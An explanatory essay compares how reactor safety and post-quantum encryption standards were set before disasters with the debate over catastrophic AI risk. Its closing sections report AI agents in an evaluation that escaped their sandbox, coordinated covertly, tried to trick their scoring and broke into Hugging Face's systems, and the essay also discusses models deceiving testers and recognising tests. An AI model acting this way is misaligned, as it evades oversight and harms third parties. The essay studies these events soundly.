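In 1974 many laboratories could make recombinant DNA with ordinary equipment, so the pause required many people to hold off on experiments they had ready. Making a mirror bacterium would take large investments and skills that few groups have. This makes a ban easier to agree on, but it also means hardly anyone has had to give up much, so today's restraint is poor evidence of what a laboratory would do if it were a year from success.

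Governments could lift a ban on mirror organisms as easily as NIH relaxed its guidelines, and society seems to lose little by waiting, because chemists can make mirror molecules without living bacteria. It would lose more if the ban also covered mirror ribosomes. Adamala considers ribosomes the natural place to stop because she thinks getting from there to a living cell would be fairly straightforward. But Zhu wants to build them because they could speed up drug discovery.

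The greatest difference is in what experiments can show. Martin and Rowe could make the feared bacterium in a sealed laboratory, give it to mice and count infections. If they had been wrong, the most likely result would have been a known mouse virus. Nobody can run the equivalent test on a mirror bacterium without first creating it, and a mouse experiment would not show how it would spread through soil or the sea.

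Safer experiments could reduce the uncertainty. Adamala and colleagues suggest studying how mirror molecules interact with the immune system. Researchers could, for example, expose immune cells to mirror versions of the proteins and glycans on a bacterium's surface. A strong immune response would be good evidence against the worst predictions. A weak one would support the warning but wouldn't show whether a mirror bacterium could find enough food to spread.

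## What did reactor and encryption standards achieve before a failure?

Reactor engineers faced a milder form of the problem that mirror bacteria pose. They could build and run reactors, but they couldn't let one fail near a city to study the consequences.

A nuclear reactor splits uranium atoms to release heat. The fragments, called fission products, are intensely radioactive and keep producing heat after the chain reaction stops. This heat is about 6 percent of full power at first and roughly half a percent after a day, so a reactor needs cooling even when it is switched off. If the cooling fails, the fuel can melt and fission products can escape.

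The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) set up a safety committee under the physicist Edward Teller in 1947, six years before the first civilian reactor started. In Mazuzan and Walker's *Controlling the Atom* (1984), Teller recalls that the committee could not learn by trial and error, so "the trials had to be on paper". McCullough, Mills and Teller wrote in *The Safety of Nuclear Reactors* that no runaway reactor had yet killed anybody, and that this was luck nobody could count on.

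The main American rules for civil nuclear power plants came before any serious accident at one, though there had been accidents at other kinds of reactors. A Canadian research reactor was badly damaged in 1952, a British military reactor burned at Windscale in 1957, and an accident at a small US Army reactor killed three men in 1961.

### From distance to containment

Teller's committee relied at first on keeping people away. By 1948 it had a rule of thumb for the area around a reactor that had to be under the operator's control:

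R = 0.01 √P

Here *R* is the radius in miles and *P* the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. The committee assumed that half the fission products would escape in a cloud, and that a person at the boundary would receive a severe dose of radiation. A reactor producing 10 megawatts of heat needed a radius of one mile. A large modern plant, producing about 3,000 megawatts of heat and 1,000 of electricity, would need a radius of 17 miles, which encloses about 900 square miles.

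Power companies wanted reactors close to their customers because transmission lines were expensive. In the early 1950s, General Electric put a reactor at West Milton, New York, inside a large steel shell, and nearly all later American power reactors had some form of containment. According to an early siting document in the files of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, builders used containment because they couldn't get enough distance from populated areas, and such measures were "not strictly equivalent" to distance.

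The AEC also had to decide what the containment should withstand. Teller's committee had asked designers to describe the worst plausible mishap and show that the reactor could prevent or survive it. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Ensuring Safety in the First Temple of the Atom*, people soon called such a mishap the "maximum credible accident". The concept developed into the design-basis accident, the worst event that a plant must withstand. For power reactors, this was usually a sudden break in the largest pipe carrying cooling water.

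The AEC could refuse a licence, but Congress had also told it to promote nuclear power. In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build an advanced reactor within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside safety advisers said there was too little information to be confident the reactor would be safe there. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) reports that the AEC granted a conditional permit anyway, by three votes to one, and refused to give Michigan's governor a copy of the advice. Congress responded in 1957 by making such advice public and requiring hearings on every reactor. In 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant in the finished reactor and some of its fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

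### When reactors outgrew their containment

In the late 1960s utilities ordered plants of 800 to 1,100 megawatts, when the largest in operation produced about 200. Manufacturers did not enlarge the containment buildings to match. In 1966 the AEC's advisers warned that a molten core in one of these plants might burn through the reactor vessel and the concrete floor beneath it, a scenario engineers jokingly called the "China syndrome". Containment was no longer a separate last defence, because a bad enough meltdown could destroy it.

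The AEC decided to rely on emergency pumps to prevent a meltdown by flooding the core after a pipe breaks. It had very little evidence that the pumps would work. In 1970 and 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on an electrically heated model core nine inches long. Steam pressure held the emergency water back, and about 90 percent of it ran out through the break without reaching the core.

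The test showed that the AEC had missed something in its calculations. It did not show that the pumps would fail, because a real core is 12 feet long and the model differed from it in other ways too. The agency tried to keep the results from the public and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. After the news got out, the agency held 135 days of hearings on emergency cooling and tightened the rules slightly.

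### Estimating a disaster nobody had seen

In 1957, while Congress was considering how to insure the nuclear industry, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) published its first study of a reactor disaster, *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, known as WASH-740. The study assumed a typical reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat and calculated what the worst possible accident would do. Based on expert opinion, the AEC judged a catastrophe extremely unlikely, with a chance of around one in a million per reactor per year. Time later suggested that the study's casualty figures had probably turned more people against nuclear power than any critic had.

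A 1965 update was meant to reassure people, but reactors had become larger and the estimated death toll had risen. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes two attempts to estimate the probability of a major accident for the update. One contractor, using the few operating records available, could show only that such an accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of operation. Another estimate ranged from one in 100 million to one in 10 quadrillion. The AEC didn't release the update until 1973, under threat of a lawsuit.

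By then the Atomic Energy Commission had hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead a more thorough assessment, the Reactor Safety Study, which employed nearly 60 experts. They drew event trees, which start with a fault such as a broken pipe and branch according to whether each safety system works. They then used fault trees to estimate the chance of each branch. For example, if a small pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency pumps fail one time in 100, that sequence would melt a core about once in 100,000 years. The team added up the frequencies of many such sequences.

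| Study | Worst case | Property damage | Estimated chance per reactor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| WASH-740, 1957 | 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries | $7 billion | About 1 in a million |
| Update, 1965 | 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries | $17 billion | From 1 in 500 to 1 in 10 quadrillion |
| Reactor Safety Study, 1975 | 3,300 early deaths, 45,000 fatal cancers over 50 years | $14 billion | 1 in 17,000 for a core melt, far less for the worst case |

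The injury and damage figures for 1965 come from the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*. The worst case for 1975 comes from *Rasmussen and the CANDU Reactor* by CCNR, a Canadian group critical of nuclear power.

Rasmussen had told the AEC in 1973 to expect a probability of about one in a million for an accident with serious health effects. His team estimated the chance of a core melt at one in 17,000 per reactor per year, much higher than the commissioners had been led to expect. At that rate, 100 reactors would have a core melt about every 170 years. The team also found that most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and single faults that disabled several systems at once, and much less from the large pipe break that the rules focused on.

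The executive summary drew most of the criticism. It claimed that other hazards, such as fires and dam failures, were about 10,000 times more likely than 100 nuclear plants to kill large numbers of people. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's safety work in 1975, printed a footnote with the figures explaining that the comparison counted only deaths soon after an accident. In the study's worst case, that left out more than nine-tenths of the deaths. Critics also objected to gaps in the data, mistakes in the calculations and the lack of outside review. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the summary.

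### Three Mile Island

Two months later, on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The emergency pumps started as designed, but a gauge suggested that the system held too much water, so the operators cut the flow to a trickle. About half the core melted.

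The containment building at Three Mile Island held, and less than 20 curies of the reactor's 66 million curies of radioactive iodine escaped. Walker and Wellock report that studies over two decades found no increase in cancer that researchers could attribute to the accident. This is much better evidence for an anticipatory standard than planetary protection can offer, because the feared event happened and the barrier worked. The Chernobyl accident seven years later, in a reactor without a containment building, gives a rough idea of what can happen without containment, though that reactor also had a far more dangerous design.

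The design-basis rule had a mixed result. Because of it, the plant had pumps that could have saved the core if the operators had left them running. But regulators and manufacturers had concentrated too narrowly on a hypothetical accident, the break of a large pipe, which drains a reactor too fast for anyone to interfere. This left the rule poorly suited to a slow leak, in which people have time to make the accident worse.

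General Electric had argued in the 1960s that the AEC's list of accidents overlooked small mishaps, although it was also asking for looser containment requirements. The Reactor Safety Study had pointed to small leaks and human error. In a 1977 near miss at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, a similar valve stuck open and operators also cut back the emergency water, but the reactor was at low power. Nobody made sure the operators at Three Mile Island knew about it.

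American commercial plants had run for roughly 500 reactor-years by then. The chance of a core melting in that time was about 3 percent by Rasmussen's estimate and about 1 in 2,000 by the older one-in-a-million estimate. One accident isn't enough to establish the true rate, but it is strong evidence against the older estimate. Rasmussen's ranking of the causes was more useful than his overall estimate.

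The NRC then required better training for operators, put at least two of its inspectors at each site, and opened an office to study faults at working plants. It also commissioned research on small leaks. Most of these measures could have come earlier, since the 1975 study already contained the knowledge they needed.

### What Fukushima showed about the worst case

Designing for a design-basis accident protects a plant only if the designers chose the right worst case. The Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan was prepared for a tsunami of about 5.7 metres. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut its outside power, and the emergency generators started as intended. Less than an hour later, waves of around 14 metres flooded the generators and electrical equipment, and three reactor cores then melted.

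In 2008, engineers at Fukushima Daiichi's operator calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the plant. Managers decided the result needed further study. The Onagawa plant, which was closer to the 2011 earthquake, stood on higher ground and shut down safely.

Fukushima had several backup generators, but most were in places that the same wave could flood. A plant that is safe against a six-metre wave may have almost no protection against a seven-metre one if its critical equipment is all at the same level. After the accident, regulators in many countries asked operators what would happen in events worse than their plants were designed to withstand, and American plants bought portable pumps and generators that could be used whatever the cause of a failure.

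### Replacing encryption before anyone can break it

Public-key encryption lets two computers that have never been in contact set up a secret connection. One common system, RSA, uses a large number *N* that is the product of two secret prime numbers. Anyone can know *N*, but reading the messages requires the primes, and ordinary computers have no practical way to find them when *N* has 617 digits.

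In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed how a quantum computer could factor a number *N*. The method starts with a number *a* and finds the smallest positive power *r* for which *aʳ* leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *N*. If *r* is even, *a*^(r/2) − 1 and *a*^(r/2) + 1 will usually share factors with *N*. For example, if *N* is 15 and *a* is 7, the successive powers of 7 leave remainders of 7, 4, 13 and 1, so *r* is 4. The two numbers are then 7² − 1 = 48, which shares the factor 3 with 15, and 7² + 1 = 50, which shares the factor 5.

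The difficult step is finding *r*, which takes an ordinary computer far too long when *N* is large. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can hold combinations of 0 and 1. A large enough quantum computer could find *r* quickly. A version of the same method breaks elliptic-curve systems, the other main kind of public-key encryption. Ciphers in which both sides already share a secret key are much less affected.

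No quantum computer has to exist yet for this to matter. Someone can copy encrypted data today and read it once they have the machine. The cryptographer Michele Mosca put the problem as a simple inequality. If *x* is the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the years it takes to change systems, and *z* the years until a suitable quantum computer exists, there is already a problem when:

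x + y > z

A hospital may have to keep medical records private for 20 years and need 10 years to replace its systems. Its records are then at risk if a quantum computer that can break their encryption arrives within 30 years.

### A contest to break the candidates

In December 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited cryptographers worldwide to propose replacements and to attack each other's proposals. It accepted 69 proposals as complete, and researchers broke several within weeks. NIST narrowed the field over three rounds, chose four winners in July 2022 and published the first three standards in August 2024. One sets up secret keys, and the other two provide digital signatures, which prove who sent a message.

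Two candidates were broken late in the contest. Rainbow was one of three finalists for signatures when Ward Beullens showed in February 2022 that he could recover a key for its smallest version in a weekend on a laptop. SIKE lasted longer, and NIST kept it for a further round in July 2022. Before the end of that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru had broken its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core, using a theorem from 1997.

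These attacks used ordinary computers, so the two schemes would have been worse than the ones they were meant to replace. The contest worked in that neither became a standard. But experts had studied the idea behind SIKE for more than a decade without finding the flaw, and the winning schemes also rest on problems that nobody has proved hard. In April 2024 Yilei Chen announced a quantum method that seemed to threaten the mathematics behind two of the first three standards. Other researchers found a mistake in it eight days later.

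NIST has therefore avoided depending on one mathematical idea. One of its signature standards uses different mathematics from the others, and in March 2025 NIST chose a backup method for setting up keys. Many websites and browsers also combine an old method with a new one, so an attacker has to break both.

### How fast is the change?

In a November 2024 draft, NIST proposed discouraging the most common strengths of RSA and elliptic-curve encryption after 2030 and disallowing both systems after 2035. Britain also aims to finish replacing them by 2035. The US National Security Agency requires most new equipment for national security systems to support quantum-resistant methods from January 2027.

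Adoption of post-quantum cryptography has been uneven. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, reported in October 2025 that more than half of the human traffic on its network used post-quantum methods to set up keys. A few browser makers and network companies could make that change for everybody through software updates. Adoption has been much slower for digital signatures, and for industrial machines and other equipment that owners keep for decades.

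Estimates of the threat quantum computers pose to encryption have changed even without better machines. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå calculated that breaking a 617-digit RSA key would take 20 million imperfect qubits and eight hours. In May 2025 Gidney estimated that it would take under a million qubits and less than a week. The largest general-purpose quantum processors then had around a thousand qubits. In a 2024 survey by the Global Risk Institute, experts on average put the chance that a machine able to break RSA would exist within ten years at between about one in five and one in three.

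NIST had a tested replacement in wide use while quantum computers still could not break the older encryption. The new standards have not yet faced an attack from the kind of quantum computer they were written to resist, and they cannot protect data that someone copied before the switch.

### Why these rules could come first

In both fields, people knew how the failure would happen. Engineers could calculate how much heat a reactor would produce after shutdown, and Shor had published the attack on RSA in full. Designers therefore had a specific problem to solve and could check whether a proposed defence addressed it. They did worse when the failure came from something their calculations left out, such as the operators' actions at Three Mile Island or the old theorem used to break SIKE.

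Each field also had an organisation that could get companies to comply. The AEC and the NRC could refuse a licence, so every new plant had to meet their requirements. NIST has no such power over private companies, but the US government buys so much equipment that few large suppliers can ignore NIST's standards.

The two fields differed most in how they treated people who found faults. A cipher that fails in a contest harms nobody, and the cryptographer who breaks it can publish the attack and advance their career. Testing a full-sized reactor to destruction would be expensive and dangerous, so reactor safety depended more on models and argument. That made outside criticism especially valuable, yet the AEC withheld the 1965 casualty estimates and the results of the failed cooling tests because releasing them might slow the industry it was supposed to promote.

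## Do catastrophic AI risks break the reactive pattern?

Reactor engineers and cryptographers each had a specific failure to design against, while people who worry about catastrophic AI risks have several in mind. An AI system might help someone carry out a huge cyberattack or make a biological weapon, or people might lose the ability to stop or correct the system itself.

A warning shot is a limited AI incident that could prompt action before a catastrophe. It helps only if it shares a cause with the catastrophe, investigators can find that cause, and there is time to act on it. The three risks differ greatly on these points.

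### Cyberattacks

Small cyberattacks that use AI are already happening. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites security analyses by AI companies which indicate that criminals and groups linked to governments use AI tools in real attacks. A much larger attack would probably exploit many of the same weaknesses, such as unpatched software and stolen passwords.

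Two cyberattacks in 2017 show how little a warning shot can achieve even under good conditions. In May, the WannaCry malware disrupted British hospitals by exploiting a Windows flaw that Microsoft had already fixed. Six weeks later, NotPetya used the same flaw, among other methods, to spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, causing damage that the US government put at $10 billion. By then the flaw was widely known and the fix was free, but many firms had not installed it.

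NotPetya spread within hours, so defenders had to learn between attacks rather than during one. AI could shorten the time between attacks by helping attackers find new flaws faster, though defenders can use the same tools to search their own systems. Engineers and governments could probably still study an attack far worse than NotPetya. Cyberattacks therefore fit the reactive pattern fairly well, although the first very large one could be extremely expensive.

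### Biological weapons

Smaller biological attacks might come first without anybody noticing. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax bacteria from a building in Tokyo. The cult used a harmless vaccine strain, and neighbours complained only about the smell. The authorities did not find out what the cult had sprayed until after it released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

It can also be hard to establish the cause of an attack that does kill people. Someone posted anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists in 2001, and five people died. The FBI did not close the case until 2010, and a scientific review later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. After an attack involving AI, investigators would also have to work out what the model had contributed and whether the attacker could have managed without it.

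A contagious disease would leave some time to respond, but perhaps not enough. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome. Humanity would survive most pandemics, so people could probably learn from an attack, though the loss of life would be terrible.

Some AI companies have adopted safeguards without waiting for a disaster. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies acted without first confirming that the models would provide such help.

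People disagree about whether AI models are the right place for such measures. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that information about bioweapons is already widely available online. It recommends restricting dangerous materials and equipment, which works no matter where an attacker got the information. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, calls biosecurity the most concrete catastrophic AI risk. Both could be right, because any gap in the controls on materials becomes more dangerous if AI enables more people to attempt an attack.

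### Loss of control

Small failures of control have also come before any catastrophic one. AI models have deceived people in tests, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems. Investigators of these failures have some advantages over those who studied the Comet, because they can read the system's logs and rerun the same model, though it may behave differently the second time. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

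It is much less clear whether a catastrophic loss of control would share a cause with today's failures, or how much time people would have to respond. Some researchers think today's small failures are useful precursors, while others think the most dangerous problems will appear only in systems so capable that nobody would survive the mistake.

### The argument that trial and error fails

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the general argument in *Existential Risks* (2002). He defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. Trial and error cannot work for such a disaster, so he concludes that people must foresee these threats and accept the cost of preventing them.

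This conclusion follows from the definition, since nobody recovers from an unrecoverable disaster. It leaves open whether smaller accidents would teach people enough beforehand. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues in *AGI Ruin* that for advanced AI they would not. His argument has four main premises:

- An AI system much more capable than people could kill everyone if it pursued the wrong goals.
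- Nobody could correct the mistake afterwards, so developers must succeed on the "first critical try".
- Practice on weaker systems will not be enough, because some problems first appear at dangerous levels of capability, and others return after developers have apparently fixed them.
- Developers cannot wait indefinitely. Yudkowsky expects that two years after one group can build such a system, five others will be able to.

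Retries matter a great deal when a problem is hard. If each attempt has a 20 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89 percent

With only one attempt, the chance of success stays at 20 percent. But if the first attempt had a 99 percent chance of success, losing the other nine attempts would matter much less. The second premise therefore cannot show that developers will probably fail, so Yudkowsky needs the third premise to show this.

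Yudkowsky's main example for the third premise is a system that deliberately behaves well so that its developers will trust it. He supposes that this problem appears about as early as a typical one, so about half of the problems of very capable systems would first appear after it. That estimate is based on his supposition rather than on data. Deception has since appeared in models that people can safely study, which is encouraging for researchers who want early examples. On Yudkowsky's reasoning, though, this would also mean that many other problems are still to come.

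He accepts that researchers could create some later problems early in the laboratory and practise solving them. This would work only if they correctly predicted which problems would matter and if their solutions still worked in more capable systems.

The first premise is also broad. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) breaks the path to extinction into steps: a failure has to cause serious harm in the world, the harm has to spread, attempts to stop it have to fail, and then survival or recovery has to fail as well. Evidence for one step does not establish the next. For example, an AI agent breaking out of a test is evidence for an early step but little evidence for the last. The paper also describes a path with no accident, in which people gradually hand over decisions until they can no longer take them back. Incident reporting could miss this path completely.

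Physicists faced a one-shot risk before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, when some wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They could not test this safely, so they relied on calculations, which showed that it would not. Those calculations used well-understood physics, whereas nobody can calculate what goals a future AI system will pursue.

### The argument that harms will arrive gradually

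Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case on the other side. They expect AI to spread through the economy slowly, as electricity did, and people to correct its failures along the way. In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan estimates that AI's transformative effects will take decades, and he sums up preparation for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track."

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on how organisations adopt technology. Suppose somebody tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it breaks traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owner would switch it off and the manufacturer would redesign it. A system that takes instructions too literally would therefore fail in minor jobs long before anybody trusted it with important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can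 work on before and after release, partly by using AI to detect it.

They also expect careless companies to lose. After a serious accident, the self-driving car company Cruise lost its permit to operate in California and fell behind Waymo, which had been more cautious. Steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies also raced to cut corners on safety, until regulation made them bear more of the cost of accidents.

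This record supports a reactive approach where harm is visible and easy to trace. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that social media went differently, because researchers still dispute how much harm its algorithms caused. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, although armed forces may accept risks that a business would not.

The biggest weakness is the assumption that a dangerous system would fail its early tests. A system that recognises a test could pass it and behave differently later. The July 2026 break-in is another problem because it happened during an evaluation, before any customer could have rejected the model as unreliable. Slow adoption protects people less if a system can do harm before anybody adopts it.

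Companies may also draw the wrong lesson from small failures. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, compare AI companies with NASA before the *Challenger* disaster. Engineers had found that earlier shuttle flights damaged the rubber seals, but each safe return made the next launch easier to approve. Eventually, engineers who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that it was unsafe. Barkett and colleagues argue that each model released without a catastrophe similarly makes it harder to ask for stricter standards for the next one. They chose three famous disasters because the records were detailed, so their cases show how standards slip but not how often this leads to disaster.

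The two views lead to different expectations:

| Question | If trial and error fails | If harms arrive gradually |
|---|---|---|
| Do fixes for today's models work on more capable ones? | Often not | Usually, with more engineering |
| Does deception become easier to detect? | No, more capable models hide it better | Yes, because AI also improves detection |
| What happens to careless companies? | They can stay in the race | They lose customers or permits |
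| When does AI get control of important decisions? | Possibly before anybody can check it properly | After it has been reliable in less important work |

Another few years without a catastrophe would not settle the disagreement, since Yudkowsky also expects weaker systems to be survivable. Tracking whether a fix that works on one generation of models still works on the next would be more useful. The finding that models increasingly recognise tests is some evidence for Yudkowsky's side on the second question, but it does not show that detection will keep falling behind.

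### Acting before the evidence is complete

Governments have to decide what to do while this disagreement continues, a problem Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If governments act too early, they may entrench rules that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed to serious harm.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published an essay called *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that demanding too much evidence leads governments to neglect the risks that are hardest to study. They point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used similar demands to delay regulation. They want the first AI rules to produce evidence.

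Rishi Bommasani and colleagues put more emphasis on basing policy on evidence in *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Science, 2025). But they also want governments to help produce that evidence, for example by encouraging companies to test models before release and by protecting outside researchers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) responds to the dilemma by considering public disclosure, access for outside researchers and reporting of harmful incidents. Narayanan and Kapoor also support incident reporting, transparency and protection for whistleblowers.

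There is thus broad agreement on rules that would reveal more about AI. People disagree much more about limits on who may build or release powerful models. Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons to think such limits could do harm:

- If only a few companies can build advanced models, many products will depend on the same ones, and a single flaw could affect them all. Computer worms spread widely in the 2000s partly because so many people used Windows.
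- Fewer outside researchers would have the access they need to study safety.
- Defenders could lose tools for finding software flaws, while determined attackers trained their own.
- A government would be restricting people's freedom on the basis of predictions that many reasonable people reject.

They also argue that nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough for a cost-benefit calculation, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model. This is a good objection to policies that depend on a particular number, but a poor argument for doing nothing, since the consequences of doing nothing are just as uncertain. Wiener argues for acting early because people cannot learn from a catastrophe that has never happened. That argument requires some reason to think the danger is real, but not a precise probability.

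Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their later explanation of the essay, adds that policymakers will have to react quickly to effects that nobody can foresee. Many resilience measures, such as early warning systems and better defences, would help under either view. But Narayanan and Kapoor admit that one part of their programme, widening access to powerful AI, could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

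The harm a premature rule does depends heavily on how easily a government can change it. The National Institutes of Health could easily relax its genetic engineering guidelines, but France kept its formula for the thickness of boiler plates for 37 years. A decision not to regulate can also be hard to reverse. Once a company publishes an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model works, nobody can recall every copy.

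### What earlier anticipatory standards had

Researchers often look to the history of nuclear technology for guidance on governing AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so. Critics of the comparison object that AI has far more uses than a nuclear weapon, is harder to detect, changes faster and comes largely from private companies. Hatz thinks the comparison is still useful, partly because researchers can also learn from nuclear policies that would fail for AI.

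Earlier anticipatory standards benefited from conditions that only partly hold for AI. Reactor engineers and cryptographers knew how the failure they feared would happen. Common cyberattacks and known diseases are similarly well understood. Researchers can describe possible causes of losing control of AI, such as a badly specified goal, but they cannot predict when one would lead to disaster.

Only a few companies can build the most capable models, and they need advanced chips that governments can track and restrict. Under some of the proposals that Hatz reviews, governments would control these chips much as they control uranium and plutonium. But training methods spread quickly and costs fall, so more developers will probably be able to build such models. Hatz also describes Toby Ord's study of the atomic bomb project, which Soviet spies penetrated despite its extreme secrecy. Ord concludes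 that a leading AI developer should not delay safety work in the hope of a long head start, because rivals would soon learn its main ideas.

Having few developers doesn't guarantee agreement either. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. The two countries did agree on planetary protection in 1967, probably because neither had to give up an important military advantage. AI looks more like the nuclear case, because both the United States and China consider it important to their security.

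Researchers can test for some of the dangers people fear from AI. They can try to make a model give dangerous instructions, much as cryptographers attack a proposed cipher, and publish the general weakness without hurting anybody. Testing for loss of control is harder because the model may detect the test, and a sufficiently capable one might escape from it.

AI also changes too fast for the usual way of writing standards. NIST took almost eight years from its call for new ciphers to finish the first standards. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI agents went in one year from reliably completing programming tasks that take a human under 10 minutes to completing ones that take about half an hour. An AI standard that took eight years to write would describe systems that companies had long since replaced.

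Reactor and encryption standards were also backed by a licensing agency or a large government buyer. Bengio and colleagues found that 12 AI companies had published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but that most AI risk management was still voluntary. Such backing is the missing condition that governments could most easily supply, because they can require a licence or refuse to buy without knowing whose forecast is right.

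### Auditing AI companies before a catastrophe

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed proposal for using that power. It proposes independent audits, in which outside experts would check companies' safety and security claims using confidential information, including training records, staff interviews and the internal workings of models. Auditors would examine the whole company, since a model can cause harm before its release. They would look at misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and wider social effects such as addiction.

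The proposal has four levels of assurance. The first is roughly the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI. The second gives auditors more access and relies less on the company's own statements, and they want the leading companies to reach it soon. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to audit at the third or fourth level.

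Audits would expire when their assumptions stopped being true, for example after a major change to a model. Brundage and colleagues also want one body to accredit auditors and another to supervise them. They would base the supervisor on the board that oversees American company auditors, which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Government buyers could require audits, and insurers could use the results, much as they enforced boiler and wiring standards.

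Audits could fail as steamboat inspections did under the 1838 act, when owners paid the inspectors, who had no criteria to apply. Brundage and colleagues recognise the danger of letting companies pay their auditors and call for alternatives. The lack of criteria is harder to fix. They want auditors to assess companies against regulations, industry practice and the companies' own policies, but where there are few regulations, the industry largely sets the standards it is judged by. An audit could then confirm that a company had followed its policies without showing whether those policies were adequate.

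Finding qualified auditors is also difficult. Barkett and colleagues argue that people learn to evaluate frontier systems mainly by building them, so the companies' lead in expertise grows every year. They recommend evaluators who do not depend on a developer's cooperation or money, along with confidential reporting of mistakes, as in aviation. Several organisations whose staff helped write the audit proposal evaluate or insure AI systems, so they could benefit if governments adopted it. Even so, outside auditors could find a missing safeguard or an ignored warning before an accident happens, and they would not first have to settle whether anyone would survive one.

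## What have the AI incidents of 2026 done to safety rules?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Agents are AI models that carry out long tasks by using software tools. Nobody died. Some governments already had rules for frontier AI, and legislators had drafted others, so rules adopted after the breach did not necessarily result from it.

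### The rules before July

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Companies that provide the most capable ones must assess and reduce severe risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents to the European AI Office. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to comply, but companies that don't sign it have the same duties.

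American states acted before Congress did. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* lists three main laws. Since the start of 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish their safety plans and tell the state about critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 2027. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028 under SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, days before the breach.

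Federal lawmakers also proposed changes. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill on 4 June that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That month, President Trump set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, the law professor Klonick (2026) writes that his administration also used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models. The government could therefore already stop a release, but only by using export controls for a purpose they were not designed for.

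### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran them as agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, without many of the safeguards it uses in its products. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and offline, but according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they found ways to share messages and reach the internet.

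Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed with each other were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and many looked for ways to cheat.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an outside review by METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI risks. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The most common motive in their recorded reasoning was to learn how the test was scored so they could trick the scoring system. OpenAI found that its scoring did not include the check the agents were trying to get around, so the attack did not improve their scores.

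The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems.

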